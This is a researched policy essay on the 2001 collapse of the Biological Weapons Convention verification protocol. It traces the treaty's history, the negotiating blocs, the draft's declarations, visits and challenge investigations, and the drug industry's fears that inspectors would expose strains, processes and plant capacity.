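# Commercial and security secrecy in the 2001 collapse of the Biological Weapons Convention protocol, and what it means for an AI treaty

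## The Biological Weapons Convention and the talks to add verification, 1972 to 2001

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group, the states negotiating in Geneva on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), that the United States could not support the draft, "even with changes" (State Department, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The BWC bans biological weapons but has no system for checking whether its members comply. The protocol would have added declarations and on-site visits. The talks collapsed that summer after six and a half years (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

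### What the treaty bans

The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, less than three years after President Nixon closed the American germ weapons program, and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Under Article I, members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and delivery equipment for using such agents in war. Under Article X, members agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology.

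Under the BWC, whether work with a microbe is legal depends on its purpose. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can grow the same bacterium in the same fermenter, but only the weapons plant breaks the treaty. A list of forbidden microbes would have been simpler to police. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Weapons* (2001) explained that lawmakers avoided one because medical researchers use the same agents widely and often store them in significant quantity, so a flat prohibition would stop work that has nothing to do with weapons. In his *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley* (1994), seven years before the rejection, Mahley himself said that whether a state has violated the BWC depends on its intent as well as on physical evidence.

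The physical evidence is often thin because so much of biology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and prohibited uses. Tucker contrasted biological weapons with chemical ones in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*. A chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, and agents such as sarin have no legitimate use. Relatively small amounts of a pathogen can matter militarily. A continuous fermenter can grow them from a seed culture in days, and the cleaning systems of an advanced drug plant could remove every trace in a few hours.

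The later steps of a weapons program are harder to pass off as medicine. According to the Congressional Research Service, the difficult steps are making particles the right size to inhale, keeping the agent stable and dispersing it. But a state could delay those steps until it wanted the weapon, and inspectors would then have to judge it by its laboratories and fermenters. They would need to examine production records, equipment, staff and the layout of the plant as well as the microbes. Companies and defense laboratories keep much of this information confidential.

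### What the treaty had in place of verification

The 1972 convention gives members two remedies. Article V commits them to consult one another when a problem arises. Article VI lets a member that suspects a breach complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union and the United States, could veto an investigation. No state used Article VI until Russia did in 2022.

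Members also hold review conferences roughly every five years, and the 1986 conference added an exchange of information about relevant laboratories and disease outbreaks. The exchange is voluntary in practice, and participation has stayed low. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2014) counted submissions from 67 of the 170 members by mid-September 2014.

Beyond this, the treaty gave outsiders no way to check whether a government was complying, so governments had to take each other's word. In January 1976, for example, the heads of all US federal departments and agencies certified to the President that they were complying fully with the treaty.

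### The Soviet and Iraqi programs

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, ran a secret weapons program while it was a member. In 1979 anthrax bacteria leaked from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and caused a serious outbreak. The 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's program, and UN inspectors spent years trying to establish its extent despite Iraqi deception. Tucker estimated that the number of countries possessing or actively pursuing biological weapons had risen from five to roughly a dozen since the treaty took effect, and some of the dozen were members.

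These cases supported the argument for verification, but they also gave the two largest military powers reasons to doubt that it would work. In *The Limits of Modest Progress*, John Borrie, a former arms control negotiator for New Zealand, describes the United States and Russia as ambivalent from the early stages of the talks. The two countries and Britain had tried inspecting one another's facilities in the early 1990s, with mixed success. In Iraq, a determined government seemed to be frustrating inspectors backed by the Security Council, and a treaty organization was unlikely to have more power than those inspectors had.

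### From expert study to mandate, 1991 to 1994

At their third review conference, in September 1991, the convention's members set up a group of government experts, soon known as VEREX, to study verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat who later chaired the protocol negotiations, presided over its four sessions in 1992 and 1993. The experts identified 21 possible measures. Some need no access to a site, such as declarations, satellite surveillance and the monitoring of scientific publications. Others send people into a plant to interview staff, audit records, identify key equipment or take samples. The review conference's criteria for judging each measure already included its implications for the confidentiality of commercial information.

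In its *Report* (1993), the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts agreed that no single measure could conclusively separate prohibited from permitted activity. A combination, such as declarations with visual inspection, might do better, though some weaknesses would remain and some combinations could make them worse. Overall, the experts judged that some of the measures would help strengthen the Convention, which is a much weaker claim than that compliance could be verified.

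The experts also had some evidence on secrecy from two trial inspections. The Netherlands and Canada had held one at a large vaccine facility, and Britain had held the other at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments told the group that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial confidentiality. This evidence was limited, since it covered only two sites and came from governments reporting on their own exercises. The experts agreed that protecting commercial information needed more work before they could reach consensus on it, and they left the question for later.

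A majority of members then asked for a special conference on the report, and 80 states attended it in Geneva in the second half of September 1994. Mahley set out the American test for a good protocol there, before the negotiations began. He defined "effective verification" as measures that give enough confidence of detecting any militarily significant violation in time for other states to take countermeasures. He added that such a system should also protect security and industrial information unrelated to the treaty. He stressed how hard it would be to meet this standard in biology and called even the looser aim of "compliance enhancement" an extremely complex task.

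The conference created the Ad Hoc Group and asked it to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. The measures it was to consider included "possible verification measures", in the words of the mandate as *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper written after the US withdrawal, quotes them. The mandate named four topics:

- definitions of terms and objective criteria, such as lists of agents and threshold quantities;
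- the existing information exchange, and ways to build a stronger version of it into the new regime;
- a system of measures to promote compliance, drawing where appropriate on the VEREX list;
- measures to put Article X, on peaceful exchange, into full effect.

Two sentences followed the list of four topics. Under one, the group was to frame its measures so as to protect sensitive commercial proprietary information and legitimate national security needs, a condition already included in the BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994). Under the other, it was to avoid harming research, international cooperation and industrial development. According to the BWC Special Conference's *Summary Record of the 8th Meeting* (1994), the Chinese delegate was surprised that these two sentences, unlike the four topics, had no dash in front of them. Tóth replied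 that delegations had apparently agreed on this in informal consultations. As laid out, the text made the protection of secrets a condition on everything the group might propose.

The mandate had no time limit and continued after the talks ended. Members later set up the BWC Working Group to strengthen the treaty, and its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) restates that the group does not supersede the mandate.

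### The Ad Hoc Group, its consensus rule and its blocs

The Ad Hoc Group began work in 1995 with Tóth as chair. He assigned individual subjects to delegates, who held the title Friend of the Chair. An Iranian took definitions, for example, and a Briton took measures to promote compliance. Confidentiality became a separate subject at the eighth session, under the German ambassador Günther Seibert, according to a report of the BWC Ad Hoc Group. The delegates worked on a "rolling text", a common draft with square brackets around every passage still in dispute. It grew to more than 300 pages with thousands of brackets. Tóth wanted to finish before the review conference of November 2001. On 30 March 2001 he issued his own composite text, the draft that Mahley later rejected, which contained the compromises Tóth thought most likely to win general agreement.

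Tóth had to aim for general agreement because the group worked by consensus, so a decision passed only if no participating state objected. At the closing meeting of the 1994 conference, the Nigerian delegate complained that the final report did not state this rule. Tóth pointed to a paragraph under which the group would adopt its rules of procedure and its report by consensus, and the conference accepted this as a sufficient guarantee. By Tucker's count, 56 countries were participating in 2001, and any one of them could block the protocol.

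Borrie points out that the other states could formally have gone on without the United States. But many of them had misgivings about a compliance system that left out the Americans and their large biotechnology industry. According to Tucker, Tóth also saw no sense in going on without them. Because the US industry was so large, an American objection carried more weight than the same objection would have from most other states.

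States in Geneva caucus in regional groups that date from the Cold War, though they divided differently over verification. The BWC Special Conference's *Draft Final Report* (1994) shows the groups' relative size. Ten of the conference's 20 vice-presidencies went to the Non-Aligned and other states, six to the Western Group and four to the East Europeans.

The Western Group included both the strongest supporters of a protocol and the United States. Borrie judged that US positions on declarations, visits and investigations helped to dilute the text. The day before Mahley spoke, the Congressional Research Service reported that the United States still disagreed with its Western allies as well as with developing countries.

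Borrie recalls that Russia said little except to press for definitions and "objective criteria". He believed that these proposals would have narrowed the ban. The convention bans any agent that lacks a peaceful purpose, including agents that nobody has invented yet, and fixed lists and thresholds could be read as permitting anything outside them.

Among the Non-Aligned states, Borrie counts Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan as hard-liners who wanted as little verification as possible, with China taking a similar position. Developing countries also wanted more technology transfer and freer trade in biotechnology in return for accepting inspections. Some demanded an end to export controls such as those of the Australia Group, an informal group of states that restrict sales of sensitive agents and equipment. Two weeks before the rejection, USINFO (2001), a US government news service, carried testimony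 in which Mahley called export controls the "lightning rod" for disputes over the purpose of the negotiations.

It is hard to tell how much the hard-liners wanted a protocol of any kind. On the day of the American rejection, the Indian ambassador said he was confident that the group would conclude one (Sood, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, 2001). Borrie thought the hard-liners were no keener than the Americans, and a government that expects someone else to block a text can praise it with little risk of being bound by it.

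### Company secrets and foreign inspectors

Confidential business information is commercially valuable information that a company keeps secret, such as a production strain or the details of a process. Diplomats in Geneva usually called it "proprietary information." The category is wide in biology. Mahley's examples in 2001 ranged from a plant's overall capacity, which reveals the size of its market and its profit potential, to the physical arrangement of a production line. An attentive visitor might infer some of this by walking through the plant.

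Most states in the talks had less of this information to lose. In the last week, one delegation, which Mahley quoted without naming, called it "the concern of only a few advanced countries" and asked the group to delete all mention of it from the final text.

Drug companies open their plants to national regulators but are alarmed by treaty inspectors. A company goes to a regulator by choice, because it wants to sell a product. It hands over details of its process in exchange for a license, and if an official leaks them, it can turn to its own country's law. A treaty inspector works for an international organization and may be a foreign national, perhaps from a country with competing firms. The company did not choose the inspection, which its government accepted on its behalf, and gets no license from it.

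A government also could not easily exempt its own firms. Tucker called equal treatment the "golden rule" of multilateral arms control, meaning that if the United States wanted inspectors in Russian or Iranian plants, it had to accept the same monitoring at its own plants.

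## What the 2001 draft protocol would have required

Tóth's composite text, the UN's *Protocol to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development* (2001), was 210 pages long, much shorter than the rolling text. It had 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices of reporting forms. In *The Composite Protocol Text*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) compared the two drafts article by article and found that Tóth had mostly kept the agreed passages and written compromises for the disputed ones. All three worked at British universities and favored a protocol, which is relevant when they call a compromise "reasonable."

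Article 16 would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with about 250 staff, in The Hague or Geneva. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes three parts. A conference of all members would meet once a year to settle policy. A Technical Secretariat under a director-general would collect declarations and send out teams. An Executive Council of 51 elected states would sit between the two and vote on contested visits and on investigations. Western states would hold 12 seats, African states 11, Latin American and Caribbean states nine, East Asian and Pacific states seven, East European states seven, and West and South Asian states five.

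The protocol would have entered into force 180 days after 65 states had ratified it, including a minimum number from each region, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. No single state could have blocked it by refusing to ratify.

Suppose a private company runs a vaccine plant in a member state, with 300 square meters of high-containment space, meaning rooms that keep dangerous microbes from escaping.

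### Declarations

Each state would first have made two declarations about its past, within 180 days of the protocol taking effect for that state. One would have covered any offensive weapons program between 1 January 1946 and the date the state joined the convention. The other would have covered its biodefense work, meaning research and preparation to protect people against biological attack, over the ten years before the protocol took effect.

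After that, states would report every year by 30 April. Article 4 set out what triggered a declaration:

- **Biodefense programs.** Every state with a program would summarize its aims and its research, development, testing, evaluation and production. It would also fill in a separate form for some of its biodefense facilities, though not for the smaller ones.
- **Maximum-containment laboratories.** States would declare all of them.
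- **High-containment facilities.** States would declare those larger than 100 square meters, but only if they had produced vaccines, done certain other kinds of production or genetically modified a listed agent.
- **Plant-disease laboratories.** The same floor of 100 square meters applied to containment facilities for plant pathogens.
- **Work with listed agents and toxins.** It counted only in combination with specified production equipment, certain kinds of genetic engineering or certain kinds of aerosol work, in which a laboratory turns the agent into airborne particles.
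- **Production plants.** States would declare plants making vaccines, microorganisms or biological control agents, such as microbes that kill crop pests, under specified circumstances.

The list of agents covered human, animal and plant pathogens as well as toxins. Under Article 3, the list was not exhaustive, and an agent missing from it could still be relevant to the convention. The list only determined who would fill in a form and what they would report on it, so it left the general ban of 1972 intact.

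Most drug and antibiotic makers would have faced much lighter requirements. The last paragraph of Article 4 required only general information on certain plants that use microbes to make products for public sale. These plants would have been exempt from random visits at least until the first review conference, due within five years of the protocol's entry into force. Brugger notes in *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* that the exemption covered many large pharmaceutical companies.

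On the form, a biodefense facility would have given the total amount of listed agents and toxins it had held over the previous year, and the highest total it had held at any one time. It would have given both as ranges, such as up to 10 grams or 10 to 50 grams. Both figures combined all the agents and toxins, so a reader could not have learned from them how much anthrax the facility had.

The imaginary vaccine plant has to file a declaration because it makes vaccines in more than 100 square meters of high-containment space. In the spring, its managers complete the form in Appendix D, which draws on the protocol's lists of agents and equipment. They send it to their own government, which forwards it to the Technical Secretariat. Every member state has the right to review every other state's declarations, so the company would have to assume that governments with competing firms would read its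 form.

The managers would have had little room to refuse, because the protocol made declaring a duty of the state and obliged each state to pass the laws needed to carry it out. The content of the form protected the company at this stage. Pearson and colleagues held that it required no commercial proprietary information, and pointed out that Tóth had dropped a proposed question about one common type of safety cabinet. Even a form that asks for no secrets can reveal something to a rival, such as that a competitor has started work with a new agent. But the burden was light compared with that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Several European countries expected to declare only tens of facilities each under the protocol, while Britain alone had declared more than 550 plants at over 150 sites under the chemical convention.

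A government that failed to submit its annual declaration would have lost privileges in stages. After six months, it would have lost access to other states' declarations, and the Executive Council would have considered further measures. After a year, more measures would have followed automatically. The possible penalties included losing a seat on the council or a vote in the conference. If the director-general thought a state had left out a facility, he could have asked it to submit the missing form.

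States would also have reported their yearly exports of four dual-use items, including certain fermenters, but only as aggregate figures, not individual sales. Tóth left out the provisions that some developing countries wanted for overturning export refusals.

### Transparency visits

A declaration is only a government's own account, so Article 6 provided for visits. The Secretariat could have made at most 120 a year worldwide. Between half and three quarters of them, or 60 to 90, had to be transparency visits, which would have gone to randomly chosen declared facilities and implied no accusation. Another six to 30 had to be voluntary assistance visits, made at a government's invitation to help with declarations or give technical advice. Those two minimums left at most 54 visits a year for clarification visits.

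The more facilities a state declared, the more likely it was to be drawn for a transparency visit, but several limits spread the visits more evenly. No state could receive more than seven visits in a year, every state that declared facilities would receive at least two in five years, and no single facility could receive more than three in five years.

Any one plant would rarely have been visited. Suppose the vaccine plant's government has declared 40 facilities open to random selection. If the country receives the maximum of seven visits in a year, the plant has a chance of about one in six of being picked that year. If the country receives the minimum of two visits in five years, the chance falls to one in a hundred a year.

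Suppose the draw picks the plant in June. Its government gets 14 days' notice, with the facility's name and the team's expected arrival time. The managers can use the two weeks to reschedule sensitive work, put away documents and agree with officials on a route through the building.

The team has at most four members. They may normally bring instant-developing cameras, voice recorders, protective equipment and personal computers, none of which would let them take or test a sample, so they have to judge the declaration by what they see, hear and read. Only the host may operate the cameras, and it decides whether the team may use its other equipment. The host also receives copies of all the information the team obtains.

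The visited state also had discretion over the nature and extent of all access inside the facility and to the information it contained, though it had to give the team enough access to fulfill its mandate. These two rules could conflict. If a team thought it had seen too little to do its job, the state could answer that any further access was at its discretion.

The visiting team therefore leaves the vaccine plant with only photographs that the host took, and notes and recordings of which the host has copies. The Secretariat's staff see this material. The company can withhold a production strain, a process record or a whole room only if its government agrees, because the draft gave the right to protect information to states and gave companies no separate right. A government that wanted to look especially open could therefore protect less than the company wanted.

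The stated purposes of the visits were to increase confidence that declarations matched what facilities did, to encourage complete declarations and to give the Secretariat an up-to-date understanding of declared facilities. States had disagreed over whether visits should confirm that declarations were accurate, but both sides could accept the word "confidence". A host could also ask the team to stay up to two days longer to give technical help, which made visits more attractive to countries with few experts.

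### Clarification visits

A clarification visit started from a specific question. Under Articles 6 and 8, a state could ask another about an "ambiguity, uncertainty, anomaly or omission" in its annual declaration, and the director-general could raise such questions too. The first steps were letters and a meeting. Under Article 8, a state had 20 days to answer another member's request.

If the answers did not settle the matter, the director-general could suggest that the state offer a visit. The state would have 21 days to do so. If it offered none, he would report to the Executive Council, which could choose among several responses, including voting to impose the visit. If it did, the state would receive seven days' notice. A government that wanted no visit would have at least four weeks between the suggestion and the team's arrival, and longer if the council took time to decide.

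The procedure also applied to undeclared sites, though less directly. A state could ask about a facility that seemed to meet the criteria for declaration but had not been declared. The state asked could choose whether to answer under the procedure in Article 6 or through the looser consultations in Article 8. The director-general could request a declaration for such a site but could not open a clarification procedure. Western states had wanted these visits to be mandatory and to cover undeclared sites, but many non-aligned states opposed both.

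In September, the imaginary vaccine plant gets a question of this kind. Another government has compared this year's form with last year's and noticed that the plant now reports a large new fermenter but no new product. The managers draft a reply, and their government sends it. At this stage the plant provides only an explanation, which the managers can try to word without revealing the product they are developing. If they say only that the equipment is for a future vaccine, the other government may accept the answer or press for a meeting.

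If the exchange ended in a visit, the rules of a transparency visit would apply, including the limit of four people, the host's control of the cameras and its right to withhold sensitive information. A team on a random visit could accept a general tour, but this team would be there to ask about one fermenter, and a tour of the rest of the plant would not answer its question. If the company's secret involved the same fermenter, the company would have a reason to answer fully by letter, because a good answer could prevent the visit.

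### Challenge investigations

Visits would have dealt with declarations, but a state that suspected another of breaking the convention itself could have requested a challenge investigation under Article 9. A facility investigation would have examined a particular site, while a field investigation would have examined an area where someone might have used or released a biological agent, including an area with an unusual outbreak of disease.

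The requesting state had to supply evidence such as the approximate time and place of the alleged activity. For outbreaks, press reports alone were not enough. The director-general checked that the request was complete, and the Executive Council then voted under one of five rules. Under all five, only the votes of members present and voting counted. The last column shows the number of votes needed if all 51 members took part.

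| Type of investigation | Rule | Votes with 51 voting |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | Goes ahead only if a majority approves | 26 to start it |
| Alleged use, on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless three quarters object | 39 to stop it |
| Alleged use, on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority objects | 26 to stop it |
| Disease outbreak, on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless two thirds object | 34 to stop it |
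| Disease outbreak, on another state's territory | Goes ahead only if a majority approves | 26 to start it |

A state that believed it was under attack could have brought investigators onto its own soil almost automatically, but a state that suspected a secret weapons plant abroad would have had to win a vote. The Western and East European groups would have had 19 seats between them, so even voting together they would have needed seven more votes from other regions. The same rule would have applied to a suspicious outbreak in another country, such as the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

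The draft also allowed a field investigation to become a facility investigation if investigators found a facility "directly relevant" to the concern. This required a new request and the same majority vote as any other facility investigation.

Once the council approved a facility investigation, it would have moved much faster than a visit. The draft gave the state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrived in the country and required it to give access to the site within 108 hours of the notice. The team could have up to 25 members in no more than two groups, and it could work for 84 consecutive hours unless the state allowed more. Tucker estimated that the cleaning systems of an advanced plant need only a few hours, far less than the four and a half days the state could take before giving access. Field teams could have up to 30 members and stay for up to 30 days, and the state had to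 let them into the area within 48 hours of their arrival.

In an investigation, inspectors would begin with the least intrusive methods and go further only as their mandate required. The inspected state could protect secrets through managed access, which would let it limit what inspectors saw provided it tried to answer their questions by other means. It could cover sensitive equipment, limit the team's time in a room, or close off "particularly sensitive" parts of buildings that had nothing to do with the investigation. The two sides would negotiate over access, and the state would have the final decision.

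The state could also refuse to let the team take samples during a facility investigation. If the team collected samples or documents, the state could ask that particular items stay on site if removing them would endanger national security or commercial secrets. The state had a right to copies of all the information the team gathered.

A state that gave investigators less than full access had to make "every reasonable and feasible effort" to show its compliance in some other way. Article 1 added that no state could use its right to protect information to conceal a breach. Neither rule let investigators override a refusal of access, which could only count against the state later, when the council considered their report.

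The vaccine plant would be very unlikely to face an investigation in the same year as a visit and a clarification request. Pearson and colleagues expected investigations to be extremely rare because they would always be highly political. But suppose that in November the government that asked about the fermenter alleges that the plant is growing anthrax for weapons, and 26 council members agree to an investigation. A team of 25 arrives and asks to sample the fermenter. The company fears that a sample would reveal its production strain, so its government refuses. Officials then have to offer an alternative, such as letting investigators read the batch records with the growth conditions covered or interview the staff who run the equipment.

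More people could have learned about the plant at this stage than at any earlier one. The investigators would have seen the site, and other states could have sent observers. The investigators' final report would have gone to the Executive Council, where 51 governments could have considered it. If the council had found a violation, it would have circulated the report to every member before the conference met. The conference could then have restricted the state's rights under the convention, recommended collective action against it or taken the case to the United Nations.

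The company had one protection against a malicious accusation. If the council decided that the requesting state had abused its right to request investigations, it could suspend that right or the state's right to sit on the council. But the suspension would come after the investigators had left, and would not recover any information they had taken.

### The confidentiality rules

The access provisions determined what inspectors could learn, while separate rules governed how the organization handled information it held. Article 11 contained six paragraphs on confidentiality, and Annex C held the details. Article 1 also obliged the organization to carry out all its duties in the "least intrusive manner" possible.

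These handling rules were among the least disputed parts of the draft. According to Pearson and colleagues, the annex came almost unchanged from the rolling text, where only one of its paragraphs was still in square brackets. That paragraph, which Tóth kept, required the observers whom states could send to an investigation, and the observers' governments, to protect any confidential information they acquired. The imaginary company would have cared about this rule more than most of the others, because the observer might come from the country that made the accusation.

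The lack of brackets suggests that delegations were much closer to agreement on how to store secrets than on which rooms inspectors could enter, but it does not prove that they had all accepted the storage rules. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention* (2000) included a note that the draft was without prejudice to delegations' positions, so a government could leave a passage unbracketed and still reject the whole draft.

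The protocol's designers borrowed much of their system from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already had a confidentiality annex in force. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the OPCW, the organization that carries out the chemical treaty, to require only the minimum information it needs to do its work promptly and efficiently. The OPCW must also ensure that inspectors and other staff meet the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. The duty to protect information covers both civil and military sites.

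Tóth's text applied the same three standards to recruiting staff. Pearson and colleagues wanted it to mention maintaining those standards as well as securing them, because the chemical weapons organization was having trouble keeping its expertise and experience. Turnover is also a problem for secrecy, since inspectors who leave take with them what they learned about the plants they visited.

The rolling text had contained language on waiving the legal immunity of the organization and its director-general. Tóth left it out, as the drafters of the chemical treaty had done. Pearson and colleagues approved because they thought that such a clause would express a lack of confidence in the organization from the start, and that the conference of member states could decide on a waiver if the need arose.

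If the vaccine plant's process turned up at a competitor after an inspection, the company that owned the plant would first have to show that the leak came from the organization. It would then probably need the member states to lift the organization's immunity before a national court would hear its claim. The company could not bring that request to the conference itself, because only states would have a seat there.

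## What drug and biotechnology companies feared from inspectors

Companies could not recover a secret once it leaked, so they had good reason to keep inspectors away from it. American drug makers made this case mainly through their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA). In a July 1998 position paper, PhRMA warned that declarations and inspections could expose commercial plants' proprietary information and damage their reputations. It also expected new regulatory expenses that would eventually affect the price and supply of medicines. Amy Smithson, an arms control researcher, quoted the paper in BWPP's *Do we need verification for the BWC and how could it look* (2011), an online debate among specialists. She thought the fear of lost secrets was exaggerated, as did a group of industry scientists she had worked with.

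### The secrets inside a biological plant

The most valuable secret in a biological plant may be its production strain, a microbe that the company has selected or engineered to make its product well. A thief who took a few living cells could grow as much of the strain as the company has. In a law of November 1999, Congress observed that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment" and that losing it during an arms control inspection could cost billions of dollars. A drug industry trade magazine published a summary of the law in August 2000 alongside Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues' article *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*.

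Sampling was the most obvious way for a company to lose a strain to inspectors. Roger Majak, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told a hearing on 13 September 2000 that a company's confidential information could lie in the genetic material of a living organism (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). He said inspectors with a sample could reproduce in quantity what the company had spent huge sums to develop, so he called sampling at biological plants "out of the question."

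Mahley said in his written testimony for the same hearing that a sample of a chemical product only confirms what the product is, while a sample of a proprietary organism could also reveal the process behind it. The testimony was published as International Information Programs' *Ambassador Mahley Gives Status Report on BWC Compliance Protocol* (2000).

Companies guard that process too. It includes the growth medium (the nutrient mixture that feeds the microbes), temperatures, timing and purification steps. Chemical companies have similar secrets, but their reactions take place inside opaque vessels. Mahley thought these companies could protect the valuable part by covering computer screens and controlling samples. He said that in a biological plant, the growth medium and the configuration of the equipment are often proprietary and much harder to hide. A visitor might learn about the medium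 from the labels on drums in a storeroom, and about the purification method from the order of the machines.

A plant's total capacity, one of Mahley's examples in July 2001, is worth hiding because it lets a rival judge whether to enter the same market and how large a plant to build. Suppose a vaccine plant has two 1,000-liter fermenters, each liter yields about 100 doses, and the plant can run both fermenters 20 times a year. A rival who sees the fermenters, and knows the usual yield and timing for that kind of vaccine, can work out that the plant can make four million doses a year. At ten dollars a dose, the company is preparing for a market of up to $40 million.

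Nothing in this calculation looks like a secret, since anyone in the trade may know the usual yields and a fermenter's size is plain to see. Mahley argued that a trained observer can combine such innocent-looking details, which makes it hard for a company to decide what to cover. Managers also cannot hide the size of a production hall the way they can lock a strain in a freezer.

Majak believed that biological companies had more secrets to protect than chemical ones. The chemical industry is older, and much of what its plants do has already been published. A chemical company's secret is often a single catalyst or technique, which it can withhold from inspectors fairly easily. Biological companies have published far less about production, so a visitor sees more that competitors don't already know.

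Stolen information could also save a competitor money. In testimony on 10 July 2001, published as *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (International Information Programs, 2001), Mahley pointed out that companies spend enormous sums on research that never leads to a viable product. A rival with the details of a working process could skip the failures and sell the same product more cheaply.

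Of these secrets, Tóth's draft protected strains best, and much better than a plant's layout and capacity. A stolen strain was the industry's most alarming example, but the draft limited sampling, so a strain could leave the plant only if the government consented or an inspector stole it. A few cells are easy to hide, but taking them would have been a crime, not a normal result of the visit. Four inspectors walking through a production hall, however, would see roughly how big it was unless the company covered the equipment or kept them out.

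### Reputation and cost

An inspection could damage a company's reputation even if nobody stole anything. Majak told the subcommittee that biological weapons work leaves no reliable signs. The agents occur in nature, and breweries and bakeries use the same kinds of equipment as weapons makers. Inspectors who found a suspicious microbe might be unable to tell whether it came from a weapons program or from the soil outside. Majak therefore expected a greater risk of false positives than in chemical inspections, and he described a company's reputation as its most valuable asset.

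Protecting secrets could make this problem worse. The simplest way to guard a secret is to refuse access, but outsiders may then suspect the worst. A company might have to choose between showing its equipment to a possible rival and leaving a doubt in the inspectors' report. In his September 2000 testimony, Mahley wanted declaration rules that avoided "leaving unanswered questions that could impair the ethical reputation of U.S. facilities."

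Majak said that a protocol would benefit American industry if it helped confirm that commercial plants had nothing to do with biological weapons, especially after an outbreak of disease. PhRMA gave this benefit less weight because its members already had the trust of doctors and patients. An inspection could do little to improve their standing and might damage it.

Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told the same hearing that none of the first seven American chemical companies his office visited after Chemical Weapons Convention inspections thought the inspection had led to bad publicity. Most had wanted to limit public knowledge of the inspection, and one had wanted to advertise it.

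Brock also reported that the Commerce Department had estimated the cost of a typical inspection at about $54,000, while companies reported costs between about $6,000 and $107,000. The higher figures came from companies that included more expenses, such as outside lawyers, preparation or the closing of a production line. Brock suspected that the companies had underreported their costs, because only two of them had accounting systems that could capture them fully. Even so, these sums were tiny compared with the billions of dollars that Congress feared a company could lose if it lost a strain. The expense was a nuisance to large companies, but secrecy and reputation were more serious objections.

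### The Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994

One American drug company had already received foreign inspectors looking for biological weapons, in a visit that resulted from the exchange between the United States, Britain and Russia in the early 1990s. In January 1991, American and British officials visited four Soviet sites but could not enter some key areas. In September 1992, the three governments signed a joint statement meant to make such visits routine. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia had agreed to open its non-military biological sites at any time. According to the statement, visits would include unlimited access, samples, conversations with staff, and audio and video recording.

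In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, and drug companies became more wary of international inspections as a result. American and British teams went to four more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and the Russians again kept them out of suspicious areas. This made the exchange look worse, because an American company had received inspectors from a government that was still hiding parts of its own program. The three governments had abandoned the exchange by 1996.

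The Pfizer visit was weak evidence about what the protocol would do, because Tóth's draft gave visitors much less freedom to take samples and make recordings than the 1992 communiqué did. But companies learned from the visit that their protection depended on the officials who accompanied the inspectors. The State Department wanted the exchange with Russia to succeed for diplomatic reasons, and it did not own the secrets in the plant. Companies could reasonably ask whether the next officials would be any more careful, whatever the treaty allowed.

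### What PhRMA would accept

In January 1997 PhRMA promised "expert assistance" in developing a protocol, and its later position accepted some forms of inspection. Majak summarized that position at the September 2000 hearing, and Klotz and colleagues described it in their article. The table compares it with the text Tóth issued six months after the hearing.

| Measure | PhRMA's position in 2000 | Tóth's draft of March 2001 |
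|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Acceptable without confidential business information | Annual forms that, in the view of Pearson and colleagues, asked for none |
| Transparency visits | Opposed | 60 to 90 a year worldwide, with many drug makers exempt at first |
| Clarification visits | Opposed | Possible, and the Executive Council could impose one |
| Educational visits | Acceptable if purely voluntary | Six to 30 voluntary assistance visits a year |
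| Challenge investigations | Acceptable with a "green light" vote | Facility investigations needed a simple majority |

PhRMA accepted challenge investigations, which were far more intrusive than visits, because American companies did not expect to face many of them. An investigation required another government to make a specific accusation and win a vote, while a random visit could come to any eligible plant, even one that had done nothing wrong.

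PhRMA wanted a "green light" rule, under which an investigation could go ahead only if three quarters of the voting members of the Executive Council approved. Some states wanted a "red light" rule, under which it would go ahead unless three quarters objected. The US government had argued since 1998 for a green light rule requiring a simple majority of those present and voting, and Tóth adopted this for facility investigations. With all 51 council members voting, PhRMA's rule would have required 39 votes instead of 26. Both green light rules would have helped protect companies from malicious accusations, but PhRMA's would also have let 13 governments block an investigation of a real weapons plant.

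PhRMA's reputational argument fits this preference less well. A random visit implies no suspicion, so it should harm a company's reputation less than an investigation that begins with an accusation. Yet the joint article lists damage to facilities' reputations among industry's reasons for opposing visits. Industry may have doubted that newspapers or customers would notice the difference. The argument is stronger against clarification visits, because such a visit shows publicly that a declaration has left something unexplained.

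The US government agreed with PhRMA on much of this, though not necessarily because the companies had persuaded it. Majak said the American position did not include routine or random visits, and Mahley said he had asked for declarations without confidential business information. The government went further than the industry on clarification. Mahley told the hearing that the United States insisted on a right to have international staff ask about undeclared sites that should have been declared.

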